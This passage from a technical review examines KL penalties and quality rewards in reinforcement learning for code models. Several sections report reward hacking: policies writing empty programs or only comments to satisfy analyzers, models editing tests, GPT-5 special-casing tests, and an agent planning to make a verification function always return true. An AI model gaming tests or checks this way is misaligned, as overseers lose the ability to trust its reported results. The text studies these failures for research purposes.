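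When a problem came with tests, PPOCoder gave a program a reward of 1 for passing them all, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. Without tests, it gave 1 for compiling and −1 otherwise. It added two scores for similarity to a known solution. One was the share of the solution's syntax tree (the nested structure of its statements and expressions) that also appeared in the new program. The other compared how data passed between variables in the two programs.

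In a code completion task, PPOCoder raised the share of programs that compiled, which the reward measured, from 52.14% to 97.68%. Edit similarity, which is higher when fewer changes would turn the model's text into the original human code, rose only slightly, from 68.54 to 69.22.

This result is mildly encouraging, but the KL penalty may not be the cause. The reward was higher for code that matched the structure of known solutions, which also favors human-like code. Code completion also leaves little room for the style to change, because the human-written part of the program already determines many of the names and much of the layout.

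Shojaee and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing trivial code, but they measured the effect of removing it by compilation rate. A function that does nothing also compiles, so this rate can't show whether the code became trivial or harder to read.

### Adding a reward for quality

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, measured quality much more directly. They used GRPO to train three small models, each with and without a reward for quality, on 200 Python problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the problems to bring out differences in quality. Every run used a KL penalty with β = 0.001.

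The total reward was 20% for format, 30% for the fraction of tests passed and 50% for quality. To score quality, Robeyns and Aitchison combined existing analyzers, such as Pylint, with checks of their own. Each issue that these tools find adds to a total W, from 0.5 for a minor note to 10 for a critical fault, and the score is

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}.$$

A program with no issues scores 1. A single low-severity issue adds 1 to W, which halves the score. The score covers more than style because the tools check for security flaws and slow operations as well as poor names, missing documentation and overly complex functions.

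| Model | Quality without the quality reward | Quality with it | Tests passed without it | Tests passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

The score of 0.766 appears to come from training without the quality reward, not from the original Qwen model, since the researchers describe these as results from the final iteration and compare against a GRPO run without that reward. If every program had either no issues or one low-severity issue, the gain would mean that the share with an issue fell from 47% to 24%.

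The model could have raised its score by exploiting the analyzers without writing better code. Robeyns and Aitchison therefore showed people pairs of programs from the two Qwen models, in random order and without saying which model wrote which, and asked them to choose the better code. Participants chose the program from the model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs. In one example from the paper, the other model's program imports an unused module, while the preferred program has type hints and handles an empty list first.

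These preferences may partly reflect correctness, because the Qwen model trained for quality also passed more tests, and the researchers don't report limiting the pairs to programs that worked. Still, the result is some of the best evidence that a quality reward can improve code in ways readers notice.

The two runs provide much less evidence about the KL penalty than about the quality reward, because β was the same in both. Training with the penalty but no quality reward left faults that a better reward could remove. Those faults may have come from the original model, in which case the penalty was helping to preserve them, or they may have appeared during training because the penalty was too weak. Without a quality score for the original model or a run with β at zero, there is no way to tell which.

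At this β, the penalty had little influence over style in any case, because the quality reward would override almost any tendency of the reference model. Quality counted for half the reward, so a program with no issues earned 0.25 more than an equally correct one with a single low-severity issue. At the optimum of the intended penalty, this difference multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by more than 10<sup>108</sup> relative to the reference model. Robeyns and Aitchison used the k3 estimator in the loss, which on average penalizes the swapped divergence, but the factor at that optimum is still more than 200.

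Researchers could fill the gap with a few more runs that use the same problems, analyzers and annotators, drop the quality reward, and compare β at 0, 0.001 and, say, 0.05. Comparing only programs that pass every test would keep differences in correctness from affecting the result.

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues also combined a KL penalty with a reward for cleaner code. In their Python experiment, the weights were 0.7 for test results and 0.1 for warnings from the linter Ruff, and β was 0.1. They also trained a model to write programs for robots, with β at 0.9. After training, 11 of 80 programs had Python errors, down from 77, so the penalty didn't prevent large changes. These values of β aren't directly comparable with those in most recipes, because this method adds up rewards at every token.

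The reported results show whether the programs worked, but not how many linter warnings remained, so even the linter reward's effect on style is unknown.

### Gaming the quality score

Rewarding code quality can also cause problems. Kadam describes REAL, a method that rewards security and maintainability along with correctness. Its developers found that a policy rewarded for quality alone wrote empty programs or only comments, since an analyzer finds no faults where there is no code. In another study Kadam cites, effectively empty output scored 100% on a maintainability index and had no code smells.

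A KL penalty discourages empty programs, since the reference model rarely writes them, but it has to be large enough to outweigh the extra reward. Suppose an empty program scores 1, ordinary code scores 0.8, and the reference model writes an empty program once in a million samples. Always writing an empty program then adds 0.2 to the score and incurs a penalty of 13.8β, so the policy benefits from it whenever β is below about 0.014. The β of 0.01 that ExecuCritic uses to discourage degenerate styles would be too small here.

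Requiring the program to pass its tests is a more reliable remedy, because an empty program fails them. Masud and colleagues describe a similar rule in Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when it leads to working code. Kadam points out that a program that handles the tests as special cases still counts as correct, even though nobody could maintain it.

A model can also satisfy the analyzers without writing code that people find better. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models in three ways, including reinforcement learning with a reward that combined tests and analyzer results. The trained and original models each wrote four programs per task, and a ranker chose one based on analyzer warnings. Even after this ranking, the trained models' code had 2.5 to 6.7 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than the original models' code. But human raters scored the code from reinforcement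 learning only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

Among 440 programs that Kadam rated by hand, those in which the analyzers found fewer maintainability issues got higher ratings, with a correlation of −0.81 between issues and ratings. But once the ranker had chosen a program with few warnings, removing more of them through training made little difference to readers.

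This contrasts with the strong preference that Robeyns and Aitchison found. They compared two versions of a much smaller model, on problems designed to expose poor quality, and don't mention choosing the best of several programs. A developer might therefore get some of the same improvement without training, by generating several programs and picking the cleanest one that works. The model would keep its original weights, so it would not drift from the reference model.

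### Why agents' longer code doesn't prove that a penalty is missing

According to Kadam, SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, found that current agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as human programmers' code in 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code also scored twice as high on erosion, a measure of how far a program's structure has deteriorated. Asking the agents for good quality made their initial code cleaner, but it then got worse at the same rate.

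The benchmark can't show whether reinforcement learning without a KL penalty caused the agents' long-winded code, because it compares agents with human repositories, not with the models they were before reinforcement learning. If an agent's instruction-tuned model already wrote long-winded code, a strong penalty toward that model would have preserved the problem. Companies also rarely disclose whether they used a penalty, so nobody can sort the agents by whether they were trained with one.

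Other parts of training may also make answers longer. Kadam cites a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the usual improvement. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less per token. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.0025 if it has 400. A KL penalty doesn't remove this bias, though it may limit how much the bias changes the policy. Kadam notes that neither effect has been studied directly as a cause of verbose code.

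The task also matters. In the benchmark, an agent keeps building on its own earlier work, whereas contributors to an open-source project may review and reorganize one another's code. A person who kept adding features without cleaning up might also end up with a sprawling program.

In Kadam's comparison of thirteen current models, those that solved more new contest problems also had fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96) and higher scores from a judging model (0.90). Agents that resolved more repository tasks also produced code that was less eroded (−0.97). If the stronger models have had more reinforcement learning on tests, as seems likely, that training hasn't made their code worse overall.

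These correlations can't show that reinforcement learning is harmless either. The stronger models may also be larger and have better training data, which could outweigh any damage. To isolate the effect of the penalty, a developer would have to train the same model twice, changing only β.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

A KL penalty might also help code by keeping the policy from gaming its reward. The best-known measurements of such gaming come from text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. As a policy moved away from its starting model, both scores rose at first. Later the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's fell, so further training made the text worse.

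At a given divergence from the starting model, policies trained with a KL penalty scored no better with the large reward model than policies trained without one. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites earlier work as evidence that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve performance. Its own method penalizes large gradients instead. In one experiment, a small model learned to fool a language model judging its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The gradient grew as this happened, and penalizing large gradients prevented the reward hacking. The method does not hold the policy near its starting point, so even if it reduced reward hacking in code, it would not directly protect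 the model's coding habits.

Lian describes the short answers that GRPO produced with a small β as reward hacking. But the task was an arithmetic puzzle, so the result doesn't show that a small β leads a code model to cheat on tests.

### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

Unlike random errors in the reward, mistakes in a set of tests don't average out over training. A wrong program that passes a weak set of tests once will normally pass again, so the algorithm will keep rewarding it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether a policy learns to exploit such mistakes when β is zero.

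Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a common benchmark. In five runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. In another five, it came from a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each run lasted 400 steps.

2,821 programs were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the larger set. Because the larger set also has errors, Zhang checked all of them and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. These programs mostly looked like honest attempts with bugs. The weak tests made the model seem about 8 percentage points better during training than it was.

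But the policy did not learn to write more of these programs. Their share of the rewarded programs was already at its long-run level in the first few steps, and the untrained model had made the same mistakes. The models trained with the larger test set did only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, and the share of wrong programs stayed flat in one and fell in the other. The share did not grow in a run with twice as many steps either.

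This is close to what the filtered model would do. The objective doesn't guarantee that result when β is zero, but it happened anyway, so a KL penalty would have had little gaming to prevent. Zhang limits the finding to small models, short tasks and short training. The experiment also didn't test whether the correct programs became harder to read.

### Tricks that work on every problem

Some ways of gaming tests work on many problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows why these might spread faster than ordinary bugs. Li and colleagues used multiplication instead of code, and a network with only about 102,000 parameters, so they could calculate the probability of every possible answer exactly.

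The network learned 64 multiplication problems. For each one, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, while in others many problems shared one. At the start, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted answers.

When each of the 64 problems accepted a different wrong answer, training with GRPO and no KL penalty reduced the share of responses that gave the accepted wrong answer by about 10 percentage points. The network uses the same parameters for all the problems, so when the other 63 rejected an answer, the network also became less likely to give it on the one problem that accepted it. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, none of them rejected it, and its share rose by about 66 points.

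Li and colleagues then varied β, using exact gradients instead of samples. With a different wrong answer for each problem, raising β to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting value but lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty restored the reference model's proportions, as the formula for the optimum implies, but in this case training without the penalty would have produced better proportions. A β this large also keeps more of the reference model's rejected answers, which probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy.

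In code, an isolated wrong answer is a bug that one task's tests happen to miss, while a shared one is a trick, such as editing the test file, that can earn the reward on every task. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why Zhang saw no growth in gaming while other researchers did. They present this as a hypothesis because nobody has measured how widely the wrong answers were shared in those experiments.

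In a contrasting experiment, *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model writes programs for an arithmetic puzzle and can cheat by changing the tests. The researchers measured how often the model had cheated when its programs passed the visible tests. After reinforcement learning, models also cheated on HumanEval's short programming problems and, less often, on harder problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming.

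In some of these runs, a very small share of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning showed cheating. A KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model would then tend to preserve cheating along with the rest of that model's behavior. A penalty toward the model from before fine-tuning would discourage cheating more, although with a small β it might still be too weak to prevent cheating if that was the only way to earn the reward.

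Gaming also occurs in the largest models. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect programs that treat test cases specially, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. In another case, an agent planned to make a verification function always return true during reinforcement learning of a frontier model. Neither observation compares training with and without a KL penalty, so neither shows whether a penalty would have prevented the gaming.

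*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* suggests applying the KL penalty only to the tokens of the prompt. This keeps the policy's next-token predictions on the prompt close to the reference model's, but doesn't constrain its responses. On three tasks where ordinary training led models to game the reward in up to 100% of cases, this method kept the rate below 3%, with accuracy at least as good.

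If this also works for programming, developers may be able to reduce test gaming without constraining the program. That would help developers who dropped the usual penalty because it slowed learning. But it would also remove one reason to keep a penalty on the code itself, including its names, structure and comments.
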